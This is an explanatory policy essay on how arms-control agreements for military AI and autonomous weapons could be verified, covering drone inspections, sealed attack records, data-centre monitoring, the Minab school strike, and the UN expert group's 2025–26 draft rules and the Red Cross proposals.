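Some AI-enabled weapons also need tests that outsiders can see. An army that wants to attack with hundreds of drones has to fly them together outdoors, where satellites can photograph them and receivers can pick up their radio signals. Uncrewed aircraft need test flights, and uncrewed ships need sea trials. States could also agree on how autonomous vessels behave near other ships. In each case, however, observers can see the vehicle but can't see its software, so a swarm looks much the same to them whether people or programs choose its targets.

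Developers can test other military AI out of sight. They can use recorded images and simulations to test software that identifies targets or recommends strikes, and a closed network to test cyber weapons. They can run thousands of trials in a building that looks like any other office. With that many trials, by Laplace's rule, a ban on field tests would hinder them little if the simulations resemble combat. Combat often differs from simulations because of smoke, mud and enemy jamming, so armies still have reason to test outdoors. But a limit on peacetime tests would not stop an army already at war from testing its software in battle.

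A ban on testing autonomy would therefore be much harder to check than the anti-satellite pledge. An agreement to give notice of large drone exercises is more realistic. Governments could set a threshold by the number of drones in the air, as the Vienna Document does by the number of troops, and invite observers to exercises that exceed it. Observers could not tell whether people or software were choosing the targets, but neighbouring countries would have less reason to mistake the exercise for an attack.

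## What outsiders can observe when the capability is software

An inspector checking a ban on owning autonomous weapons has to find out what a weapon can do, while an investigator checking a limit on their use has to find out what a weapon did and, in many cases, whether a person or a program chose the target. A decision made by software, unlike the destruction of a satellite, may leave no trace outside the weapon and its control station.

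### One drone, two programs

*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) counts about 40 countries with armed uncrewed aircraft and about 30 that build their own. Normally an operator watches the video, picks a target and gives the order to fire. With different software, the aircraft could pick the target itself, using the same camera, computer and missile. A single weapon can also allow both methods. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it dives onto a target. Depending on the mission, it may switch between attacks that a person authorises and attacks that AI carries out.

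The 1987 missile treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). No equivalent test exists for AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks do not yet have methods that all experts would accept as conclusive.

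Even an inspector who understood the whole program would learn only what was on the drone that day. The owner could load another version within hours after the inspector left. Breakout may then take no longer than copying a file, which would leave other states almost no time to detect it and respond.

A state still has to build the other version and make it work. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, expected powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive development and trials, which would be hard to hide. This argument has weakened since then, because companies now develop much of the necessary software for civilian uses, and armies can test most of it out of sight unless the test involves a large swarm.

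### Four approaches to verification

Scharre and Lamberth consider four approaches: intrusive inspection, limits on a weapon's visible features, rules on its outward behaviour, and limits on computing hardware.

Scharre and Lamberth regard intrusive inspection as a weak solution as long as the owner can change the software afterwards. Inspectors might also learn too much. In *AI Verification* (2021), Mittelsteadt therefore proposes inspecting only the parts of a drone that control its weapons. Inspectors would treat the operating system and other secret parts as a closed box, assume that it contains AI, and trace where the firing mechanism gets its orders. If an order can come from the closed box, AI might be giving it. The drone passes if all orders have to come through parts that the inspectors can examine and the inspectors can trace them to a human operator.

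This reduces what inspectors need to see on the drone, but a program at the control station could send the order instead of a person, so inspectors would have to examine the station too. Mittelsteadt suggests two ways to catch later changes, both as ideas for engineers to test. Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the approved code and compare it with the code at the next visit. They could also attach a sensor that picks up the faint radiation a computer gives off as it runs, which changes when the computer runs a different program. Neither would stop an owner from removing the sensor and changing the code at the start of a war.

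Limits on visible features can be checked without examining the software. States that feared swarms of small drones hunting soldiers could ban all small armed drones, regardless of how their targets are chosen. Cold War treaties did something similar when they banned or capped whole classes of missile, because a limit on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to verify. Inspectors can see bomb bays, guns and the mounts under a wing. But armies would have to give up remotely controlled drones as well as autonomous ones, and Altmann thinks too many countries already own them. Among the smallest drones, even the visible difference between armed and unarmed ones is slight, since a soldier can tie a grenade to a camera drone in minutes.

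Rules on outward behaviour do not restrict the weapon itself or its software. States could agree on how close an uncrewed ship may come to another vessel, or on the warning an armed one must give before it fires. These rules would apply whether a sailor on shore or a program was steering. The owner could still change the software overnight, but the ship would break the distance rule only when it came too close, and the other crew would see that. The approach does not work where there is no outward behaviour to watch, as in a nuclear command post.

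Governments could also limit access to chips. In 2020, the United States cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the use of American equipment in chip factories. Similar controls could hold back a military capability that needs rare chips or a great many chips, but they would do little to stop a program that runs on a common chip.

### Data centres and onboard chips

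Most recent proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on computing hardware in large data centres. A data centre that trains an advanced model contains thousands of specialised chips, uses a great deal of power and cannot move. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament, the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. An inspectorate of that size could plausibly inspect the world's largest data centres, but it could not inspect every drone in an army that buys hundreds of thousands of them.

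Inspectors could not verify compliance just by entering a computing facility. At an enrichment plant, they can measure how far the operators have enriched the uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that permitted and forbidden computations leave no physical traces that distinguish them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to find out what a data centre is doing. Security features inside the chips could log their work, devices on the network could record the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure how much power the chips use. The other methods rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. The operator would declare what its chips had computed, and monitors would check the declaration against this evidence. They could, for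 example, repeat part of a declared computation on a computer that both sides trust and compare the results. These methods apply to thousands of chips running for months. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour the simpler measure of restricting the flow of data in data centres. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, which requires little data transfer, but it could not efficiently join a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange results. A draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) allows for such limits, tamper-proof cameras, and mechanisms to disable chips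 remotely.

These methods could support a rule on military AI if the forbidden capability needed a large data centre. A drone's targeting software does not need one, because developers can train it on a modest number of chips and run it on a small computer inside the drone. A state could comply with every limit on data centres and still copy the software to 10,000 drones.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider extending verification to the weapon itself. They propose a *guarantee processor*, a secure device attached to an AI chip that can prove what the chip has done or prevent it from doing certain things. In a drone, it might prove that the weapon cannot fire without a human order. They call this use "quite speculative". Engineers would have to turn a legal rule into something a device can check, prove compliance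 without exposing the rest of the system, and stop the owner from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war broke out. Equipping civilian drones with the device would also be difficult, because a chip can hardly detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs.

Random testing also works much better for data centres than for drones. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one in every thousand finished devices for tampering. If a state had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. With 5,000, enough for a sizeable secret data centre, it would be over 99 percent. A state that wanted 20 unrestricted drones for a surprise attack would have only a 2 percent chance of being caught.

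### When inspection reveals too much

Rivals may fail to reach an arms control agreement even when they have a reliable method of inspection. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why two rivals in an arms race seldom limit their weapons, although both would save money by doing so. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain this, because a state could prove its compliance by opening its bases. But Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see how to defeat their host.

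In their model, monitoring has to be neither too weak nor too revealing. The minimum depends on the temptation to cheat. Let a be the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and m the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. Let S be the reward for compliance, which a cheater loses once exposed, W the gain from having the weapon, k the cost of the effort, and d the weight a government gives to the next period. Cheating does not pay as long as

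d × (a + m × (1 − a)) × S ≥ d × a × W − k

With d = 0.9, S = 3, W = 5 and k = 0.2, a 7 percent chance of detection is enough if the effort has a 20 percent chance of success. If the effort has a 50 percent chance of success, monitors must detect it 52 percent of the time. A weapon that a state can acquire quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring, and forbidden capabilities that require only a software update are among the quickest to acquire.

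The formula assumes that everyone finds out as soon as the effort succeeds. This assumption is more realistic for a nuclear bomb, which a state may test, than for software that its owner can hide until a war. If only the monitors can expose the cheater, whether or not the effort has succeeded, the left side shrinks to d × m × S. The required chance of detection then rises from 7 to 26 percent in one case and from 52 to 76 percent in the other.

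The highest chance of detection a state can safely allow depends on what else the inspectors would learn. If one side needs a 52 percent chance and the other cannot safely allow more than 40 percent, they will not reach an agreement, even though both would benefit from one. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed the weaknesses of its forces. The powers were able to limit battleships because their spies could count them without inspections.

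Autonomous weapons have nearly all the features that make the conflict between inspection and secrecy severe. The forbidden part is small, resembles permitted software and can spread to many bases within hours. Inspecting it may also expose valuable secrets, because an engineer who reads a targeting program to see whether the weapon can fire on its own may also work out which camouflage or decoy would fool it.

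*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the same argument to the monitoring of data centres. Better analysis makes it easier to spot a forbidden training run, but it also lets a rival infer a laboratory's schedule or a country's reserves of computing power from the same data. A host that fears this will hand over less data, and the remaining doubt gives critics in the other country a reason to demand more inspections. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. They settled for a treaty that did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

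Daley recommends designing monitoring so that inspectors learn whether the host is complying and as little else as possible, and the host can check what they received. Whether this would work against a determined state is still conjecture.

### What a strike shows

Outsiders can often observe violations of a use restriction. After a strike, people on the ground can establish what it hit, where and when. Satellites photograph the damage, residents post videos, and investigators collect fragments of the weapon. At sea, radar records how close a vessel came. However, this evidence doesn't show whether a person made the decision to strike or approach.

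The wording of a rule therefore affects what a victim has to prove. If the rule bans all attacks by armed drones inside towns, drone wreckage in the main square is good evidence of a violation. If it bans only attacks by autonomous drones, the victim also has to prove that the drone was autonomous.

Altmann mentions some outward signs of autonomy. A weapon may react faster than a person could, or a swarm may split into more independent groups than its owner could plausibly have operators for. Such signs raise suspicion without settling the matter. Suppose a drone hits a truck in an area where jamming should have cut its radio link. Investigators begin with a 30 percent probability that a strike of this kind is autonomous. They estimate that 60 percent of autonomous strikes would look like this one. So would 20 percent of strikes ordered by a person, who might have marked the truck before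 the link failed or controlled the drone through a fibre-optic cable. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the strike was autonomous is

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56

The observed behaviour is three times as likely from an autonomous drone as from one under human control. This evidence almost doubles the probability that the drone was autonomous, but a government that retaliated on this basis would be wrong in nearly half of such cases. To be 95 percent sure, the investigators would need evidence that is about 44 times as likely from an autonomous drone as from a human-controlled one.

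Governments reasoning correctly from the same facts would also reach different conclusions if their initial suspicions differed. An ally of the attacker whose suspicion started at 10 percent would end at 25 percent, while an enemy that started at 60 percent would end at 82 percent. More clues would bring them closer together, but only if the clues were independent. A fast reaction and resistance to jamming, for example, may not be independent, because both could come from a guidance system that follows a target after a person has marked it.

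False alarms are also a problem. Suppose a country always keeps the rule but carries out three strikes a month, each with a 20 percent chance of looking autonomous. The chance of at least one false alarm in a month is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. If a single false alarm ended restraint, that chance would be too high for detection to deter cheating. In the earlier example, even certain detection stopped deterring cheating at 44 percent.

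### Nuclear orders and the Minab school

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed at a meeting in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty and included no verification. A missile looks the same in flight whether a president or a program ordered the launch, and Scharre and Lamberth had written in 2022 that an adversary would probably be unable to observe restrictions on AI in nuclear command.

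AI can also influence such a decision without making it. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American strategy for a military network that includes nuclear command and uses AI to help organise and analyse information for commanders. If software compiled a warning and a president had ten minutes to respond, any order would still come from the president. The Lima statement does not address how much of the preceding analysis a machine may do.

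The Soviet Union made a hidden change of this kind in the mid-1980s, when it introduced Perimeter, a system designed to pass on a launch order if an attack killed the country's leaders. The public learned about it only in the early 1990s. A crew in a bunker reportedly still had to release the order, but outsiders could not check that. The Lima statement may hold anyway, since neither government has an obvious reason to let a program start a nuclear war.

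The strike on a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab was far more visible. It took place on 28 February 2026, the day the American and Israeli war on Iran began. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the American airstrike was a war crime. EconoTimes also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, the Pentagon's AI-enabled targeting system, had recommended the site as a target.

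So outsiders know what the strike hit and roughly how many people it killed, but not how the school became a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. In September, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported that the American military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility, but had tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

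Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*). A company whose software runs on a military network may know little more about a particular strike than a foreign government does.

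If a person approved the target, the Minab attack was not carried out by an autonomous weapon, and even a total ban on such weapons would not have covered it. A rule requiring a person to decide could be met by hours of checking or by a single click on a list of recommendations, and the damage would look the same either way.

### Proving who went first

Under a no-first-use pledge on autonomous weapons, each side would keep a person in charge of every attack until the other side stopped doing so. The right to respond would depend on an event that both could recognise. Soldiers can recognise a gas attack or a nuclear explosion, but they might not be able to tell whether a person was in charge of an attack. Both armies might therefore sincerely believe that the other had used autonomous weapons first. An army that had deliberately broken the pledge could also claim to be responding, and neutral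 governments would not know which side to punish.

Even the first autonomous attack is uncertain. Altmann writes only that early models of autonomous weapons may have been used in Libya in 2020 and in Ukraine in 2023. A commander in a war would have much less time to investigate a suspected violation, because in past wars the second side has usually committed its own violation within days of the first.

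The parties would also have to agree on what counts as first use. Navies have long had guns that can shoot down missiles automatically. Unless the pledge exempted these guns, either side could argue that the other had been the first to use such weapons years ago.

If nobody can prove first use, the chance of detection in the condition for stable restraint is close to zero, so even the threat of severe retaliation deters very little. A government that saw no benefit in autonomous attacks could still keep the pledge, but it would have little reason to launch such attacks even without one.

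### Sealed records of attacks

In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way to produce the missing evidence without revealing military secrets. Armies would record every attack by an uncrewed weapon and seal the record immediately, so they could show it to investigators later but not rewrite it.

A recorder at the control station would save the images and data the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. A computer would then calculate a *hash* of the record, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single bit. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash. The army would keep the record, and a device with a publicly known design, which Gubrud and Altmann call a "glass box", would store the hash and the time of the command.

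A second glass box on the weapon would record when it fired, and the control station would send this box the hash immediately afterwards. The recorded time of the command has to be earlier than that of the shot. Having the hash on the weapon would also show that the weapon was in contact with the station. For weapons that destroy themselves in an attack, Altmann suggests sending their data to the station beforehand.

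Inspectors from a treaty organisation would regularly collect the hashes. Months later, when the details no longer mattered in battle, they could ask for the full record of an attack, chosen at random or because it looked suspicious. If the record's hash matched the one they had collected, the army had not altered the record since sealing it.

The proposal would largely solve the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors would see almost nothing until the information was out of date. The number and timing of the hashes would reveal how often a unit had fired, but little else. An honest army would also gain a way to refute false accusations. Armies already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks, so Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible. This is plausible for large drones, but less so for the cheap ones that Ukraine builds by the million.

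A matching hash does not prove that the original record was truthful. An army could stage the video, or tell operators to press the button whenever the software recommended it. Investigators would see a hand on the controls but would not know whether the operator had thought about the target. Gubrud and Altmann would therefore also require commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on a machine's assessment. Armies that use AI to find and rank targets would struggle to meet that standard.

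Cheats could also leave attacks off the inspectors' list. A weapon without a glass box would produce no hash, and one with a glass box might have a hidden second way to fire. The victim could report a missing attack, but might then have to prove whose weapon it was.

Random checks are more likely to expose a policy of autonomous attacks than a single one. Suppose inspectors examine a random 2 percent of all records and can recognise every autonomous attack among them. If an army lets its drones choose the targets in 100 attacks, the inspectors have an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of examining at least one of them. For a single attack, the chance is 2 percent. The first such attack already breaks a no-first-use pledge, and random checks would probably miss it. Investigating every suspicious strike would help, but if the findings took several months, they would come too late for a government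 deciding whether to retaliate.

Sealed records of this kind might not have resolved the questions about Minab either. The records start shortly before the operator selects a target, so they would miss a mistake that entered a database or a list of recommended targets days earlier. They would show only an operator attacking what the screen labeled a military site. To trace such a mistake, the records would also have to include where each target came from and what the AI recommended, and armies are likely to guard that information more closely.

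Gubrud and Altmann described their proposal as initial thinking. In 2024, Altmann wrote that it still needed development, testing and a systematic study of cheating. States could try the method before agreeing on a treaty if they found an intermediary they trusted to hold the hashes.

### Evidence for each type of rule

The table assumes that the owner does not volunteer the evidence.

| Rule | Evidence needed | Who could get it |
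|---|---|---|
| Ban on a visible class of weapon, such as all small armed drones | Weapons, mounts and launchers | Inspectors and intelligence agencies, or an enemy that recovers wreckage |
| Ban on possessing autonomous weapons | The software on every weapon, and any other version the owner keeps | Inspectors with full access, but only for the day of their visit |
| Limit on large-scale computing for AI | The number and location of chips, and what they compute | Inspectors with monitoring devices, and in part intelligence agencies |
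| Limit on where a class of weapon may attack, or what | The time, place and target of each strike | Victims, journalists and satellite operators |
| Rule on the behaviour of uncrewed ships | Distance, speed and warning signals | Nearby crews and radar operators |
| Requirement that a person decide each attack | What the operator saw and did, and how much the software contributed | A treaty organisation with sealed records, months later and only in part |
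| No-first-use pledge on autonomous weapons | Proof that a particular attack was autonomous and that it came first | Probably nobody in time to decide on a response |
| Human control over nuclear use | The procedures and software of the command system | Spies or defectors, by chance |

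## How the draft rules on autonomous weapons combine the two designs

From 2024 to 2026, the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons drafted "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last four words allowed states that wanted a treaty to work on the same text as states that did not. Diplomats called the draft the *rolling text* because the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising it. The version of December 2025 defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, but most of the draft's rules govern what armed forces do with such weapons.

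### The rolling text of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS draft covers weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. The word "can" makes capability the test, as it is in the American directive on such weapons.

The prohibitions mostly concern use. One bans armed forces from using, under any circumstances, autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, or that have no lawful use for some other reason. Another is conditional and forbids the use of autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires "in the circumstances of their use". The same weapon's effects may be predictable in a desert but not in a market.

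Only one clause restricts possession. States "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that they cannot use lawfully. They may keep or acquire the minimum they need for training and for developing countermeasures, but must destroy these weapons when they no longer need them. The Mine Ban Treaty has a similar exception for mines used to train deminers. The clause does not mention developing the weapons, although another provision requires states to take the prohibitions into account when they design and develop weapons.

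This capability restriction covers few weapons, because almost any weapon that works as intended has a lawful use somewhere. It would cover a drone that nobody can aim, confine or switch off and that chases anything that moves, but few armies would want one. Each state would also decide for itself whether its weapon had a lawful use, and the text has no verification clause. The restriction would mainly have stopped a state from making or exporting weapons that its own lawyers had already rejected.

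The more demanding provisions are listed as measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control. Commanders should limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out on its own. They should also confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects. These are conditional rules, like the old rules for submarines and mines, but easier to obey. A submarine captain had to apply the rule while a merchant ship was radioing for help, whereas an officer can set a perimeter and a two-hour limit before launch, and the weapon's software can enforce both. But the enemy cannot see these settings, so a strike that goes wrong may still look deliberate.

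Other measures on the list concern the weapon's design. A weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly, for example through machine learning during an attack, without a person's intervention. Troops should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should have a mechanism that destroys or disables it. A manufacturer can meet such requirements before a war starts, as with self-disabling mines.

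### What the group removed in 2026

The group met twice in 2026, in March and from 31 August to 4 September. UNODA lists another rolling text in June, a draft report on 7 July and a revised draft on 3 September. The July draft was stricter than the December text in requiring autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but it no longer limited their use to military objects.

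On 3 September, in den Bosch removed the clause on making and stockpiling weapons. He explained why in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. Some delegations, which he did not name, would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and changing it to "should" could have weakened obligations that states already have. He suggested that the clause could return in negotiations on an instrument. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the removal, but none of them insisted on putting the clause back.

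The chair moved the paragraphs on the human role to an informal meeting that evening, and the group held no formal session the next morning. *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (NV, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats worked on the document in private for about 15 hours. According to the Post, they removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a clause on ethical considerations, and a requirement that people verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The Post relied on documents and three sources familiar with the talks. Neither the State Department nor the Russian foreign ministry answered its questions.

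The public record fits this account but does not show who was responsible. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The American delegation had explained on 3 September that, in general, it wanted changes so that the report would state existing law accurately and make clear when a provision was not law, especially since states belong to different treaties. In den Bosch had acknowledged that some delegations did not regard certain terms in the draft as agreed terms of humanitarian law. He probably meant words such as "predictable" and "reliable". This could explain why the United States wanted them removed, but they still matter, because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon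 will do cannot judge whether an attack with it would be lawful.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The table shows what happened to some of the main provisions.

| Provision | Design | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring of weapons without a lawful use | Capability restriction | The chair removed it on 3 September |
| No significant change of mission by the weapon itself | Capability restriction, as a limit on performance | Missing from the report, according to France |
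| Predictable and reliable functioning, in the July draft | Capability restriction, as a standard of performance | Removed in the final talks |
| No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Conditional rule on use | The report does not recognise this ban, according to Brazil |
| Use only against military objects | Conditional rule on use | Gone by July |
| Human verification of targets that AI identifies | Use restriction | Removed in the final talks |

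The group also changed the phrase "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", so that "human" now describes only the judgment. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that people exercise the control. Italy noted that they may do so directly or indirectly. According to a further transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a commander might meet the requirement solely by setting limits before launch.

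Supporters of a treaty were disappointed but did not reject the result. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concludes that the report does not reflect all the progress made but is a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### A definition built on capability

The final definition covers weapons and components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". In den Bosch said the new words mean the same thing. In his analysis for EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, doubts that they do.

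Sari points out that a missile battery may receive data from a military weather station but can fire without it. Under the old wording, the station was therefore not part of the weapon. The new wording is looser and fits badly with military networks, in which one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third system may fire. The next attack may involve a different combination, so nobody can say in advance which equipment makes up the autonomous weapon. A state might have to carry out a legal review of a radar or an analysis program that is not itself a weapon.

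Sari does not think a broad definition is necessarily a flaw. Whether it causes problems depends on the rule attached to it. A navy can accept a broad definition if the rule only requires commanders to anticipate a weapon's effects, but a ban on possession would cover the navy's automatic guns and perhaps parts of its command network. The United States praised the definition as flexible and clear, but it gave up little by doing so because the report does not forbid anyone to own the weapons it describes. Negotiators who wanted to ban possession would need a narrower definition or a list of exceptions. The December text had allowed for excluding some types of systems.

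The final wording also refers to attacking a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The December draft explicitly covered a weapon even if an army could use it without killing anyone, for example to damage objects. The new phrase may exclude a weapon that can destroy only uncrewed drones, but most weapons that can destroy a vehicle can also kill the people in it.

### The Red Cross proposals

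In August 2026, the ICRC endorsed the July draft as a basis for negotiations but proposed two additions so that the text would do more than repeat existing law.

One addition would prohibit states "in all circumstances" from developing and using autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would apply to any weapon that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents a person. A *target profile* is the description against which the weapon compares what its sensors detect. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire the weapons.

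The ICRC's proposal combines a capability restriction on development with a total ban on use. It does not mention production, stockpiling or transfer. It borrows language from the Mine Ban Treaty, which defines an anti-personnel mine in nearly the same way and does not cover anti-tank mines. Similarly, the ICRC's ban would still allow an autonomous weapon to attack a tank with a crew inside. It applies to weapons "designed or used" against people, so an army could not evade it by buying an anti-tank drone and loading the profile of a soldier. But since the profile is software, outsiders would struggle to confirm that nobody had developed one.

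The other addition, a conditional rule on use, would restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military *by nature*, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. The ICRC regards it as a return to a limit in earlier drafts, including the December limit to "military objects". A tank remains a military object, but other objects become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use, and they may lose that status before the weapon arrives. For example, a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon.

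A rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature would therefore reduce the risk of a mistake between launch and impact. Attacks would still require judgement, because a tank may be parked beside a school or its crew may be trying to surrender. The rule would also stop armies from using these weapons against some lawful targets, such as a bridge on a supply route or an office building that the enemy uses as a headquarters.

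### One loitering munition in two settings

Autonomous weapons have so far mostly attacked objects that are military by nature, in places with few civilians. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observes this of guns such as the Phalanx and similar systems, in which he includes two Israeli loitering munitions, the Harpy and the HAROP. An army can launch the same loitering munition over an empty sea or a crowded city, so the risk to civilians depends heavily on where it is used.

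A hypothetical munition searches a chosen area and attacks one of the objects that match its target profile. It correctly identifies 95 percent of real targets, but also misidentifies one in every 1,000 civilian objects as a target. These rates are assumed to be the same for ships and trucks.

Over the open sea, the operator sets it to look for enemy missile boats. The area contains 4 of them and 10 civilian ships. On average, the munition will find 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 correct matches and 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 false ones. The share of civilian ships among the matches is

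0.01 / (3.8 + 0.01) ≈ 0.3 percent

Over a city, the operator sets the same munition to look for army trucks. The area contains 4 army trucks and 8,000 civilian trucks and vans. The munition will again find 3.8 correct matches, but also 8 false ones, so the share of civilian vehicles is

8 / (3.8 + 8) ≈ 68 percent

The law of war sets no maximum error rate, but a commander who knows that about two in three matches are civilian vehicles is not directing the attack at a specific military objective. The commander would also have to consider proportionality, because the explosion may kill people on the pavement even if the munition hits an army truck.

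| Rule | Missile boats at sea | Army trucks in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an autonomous weapon | Covers the munition | Covers the munition |
| December clause on making and stockpiling | Permits it, because it has a lawful use | Permits it, for the same reason |
| December ban on use with effects that the army cannot anticipate and limit | Permits the attack | Forbids the attack |
| ICRC limit to objects that are military by nature | Permits the target profile | Permits the profile of an army truck, but not of a civilian truck carrying ammunition |
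| ICRC ban on targeting people | Permits the boat profile, but forbids one of a sailor | Permits the truck profile, but forbids one of a soldier |

The boundary depends on what else is in the area, though, not on whether the attack is on land or at sea. If the operator confined the munition to a barracks yard with 4 army trucks and 5 civilian cars, the share of false matches would be about 0.1 percent, and the attack might be lawful if few civilians were close enough to be hurt. In a strait with 2,000 fishing boats, the share would be 34 percent. The December text therefore asks commanders to limit an operation's area and duration. Outsiders would find it hard to recognise a violation because they would have to know what the commander knew about local traffic.

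A commander's knowledge may also be out of date by the time of the attack. The law requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. According to Sari, the ICRC suggests that the operator of an autonomous weapon must complete this check before launch. Sari argues that the duty continues until the weapon has identified the particular object it will attack, so nobody can fully meet it at launch if the weapon is sent to find any truck of a certain type. The disagreement matters little at sea if the operator already knows that only warships are nearby. In a city, where hundreds of vehicles may enter the area after launch, requiring the full check before launch could rule out searching for a type of truck.

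The changes of September 2026 would not make the city attack lawful, because the general ban on indiscriminate attacks still applies, but they give a commander less guidance on how to comply with that ban. Under both versions, a state may build these munitions, store thousands of them and sell them abroad. Only the proposed ban on targeting people would forbid a particular use of them regardless of where the army launched them.

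### The Review Conference of November 2026

The September report left the CCW's review conference in November to decide what to do with the elements. Support for a treaty had been growing. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

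Their governments had made their case at the preparatory meeting in September, according to the United Nations transcript. Austria argued that further discussion without a clear aim would not settle the remaining disagreements, and that separate national interpretations could undermine the law. Mexico saw the gaps in the report as evidence that states now knew what to negotiate. Brazil wanted a binding protocol and said that simply extending the existing mandate was unacceptable. Panama suggested that the group meet for at most five days if it was only going to repeat its old discussions. Switzerland also wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments.

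Russia told the same meeting that existing law applies fully to weapons with AI. It saw no "convincing arguments" for additional preventive restrictions, and said that autonomous weapons have major advantages that could reduce harm. It accepted that human control is important, but wanted each state to choose how to exercise it. It also said that the group should remain a forum for discussion, and that talks elsewhere would be counterproductive.

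In its statement, the United States asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions, and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It wanted the group to explain in more detail how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, and states to voluntarily tell one another how they comply. It did not reject an instrument, and its position left room for a detailed document, but it did not call for a binding one or for prohibitions beyond existing law.

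Some other governments also doubted that the time was right for a treaty. Singapore said a premature treaty would achieve little if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. India wanted to continue deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technology. China, which has favoured a ban only on use, asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

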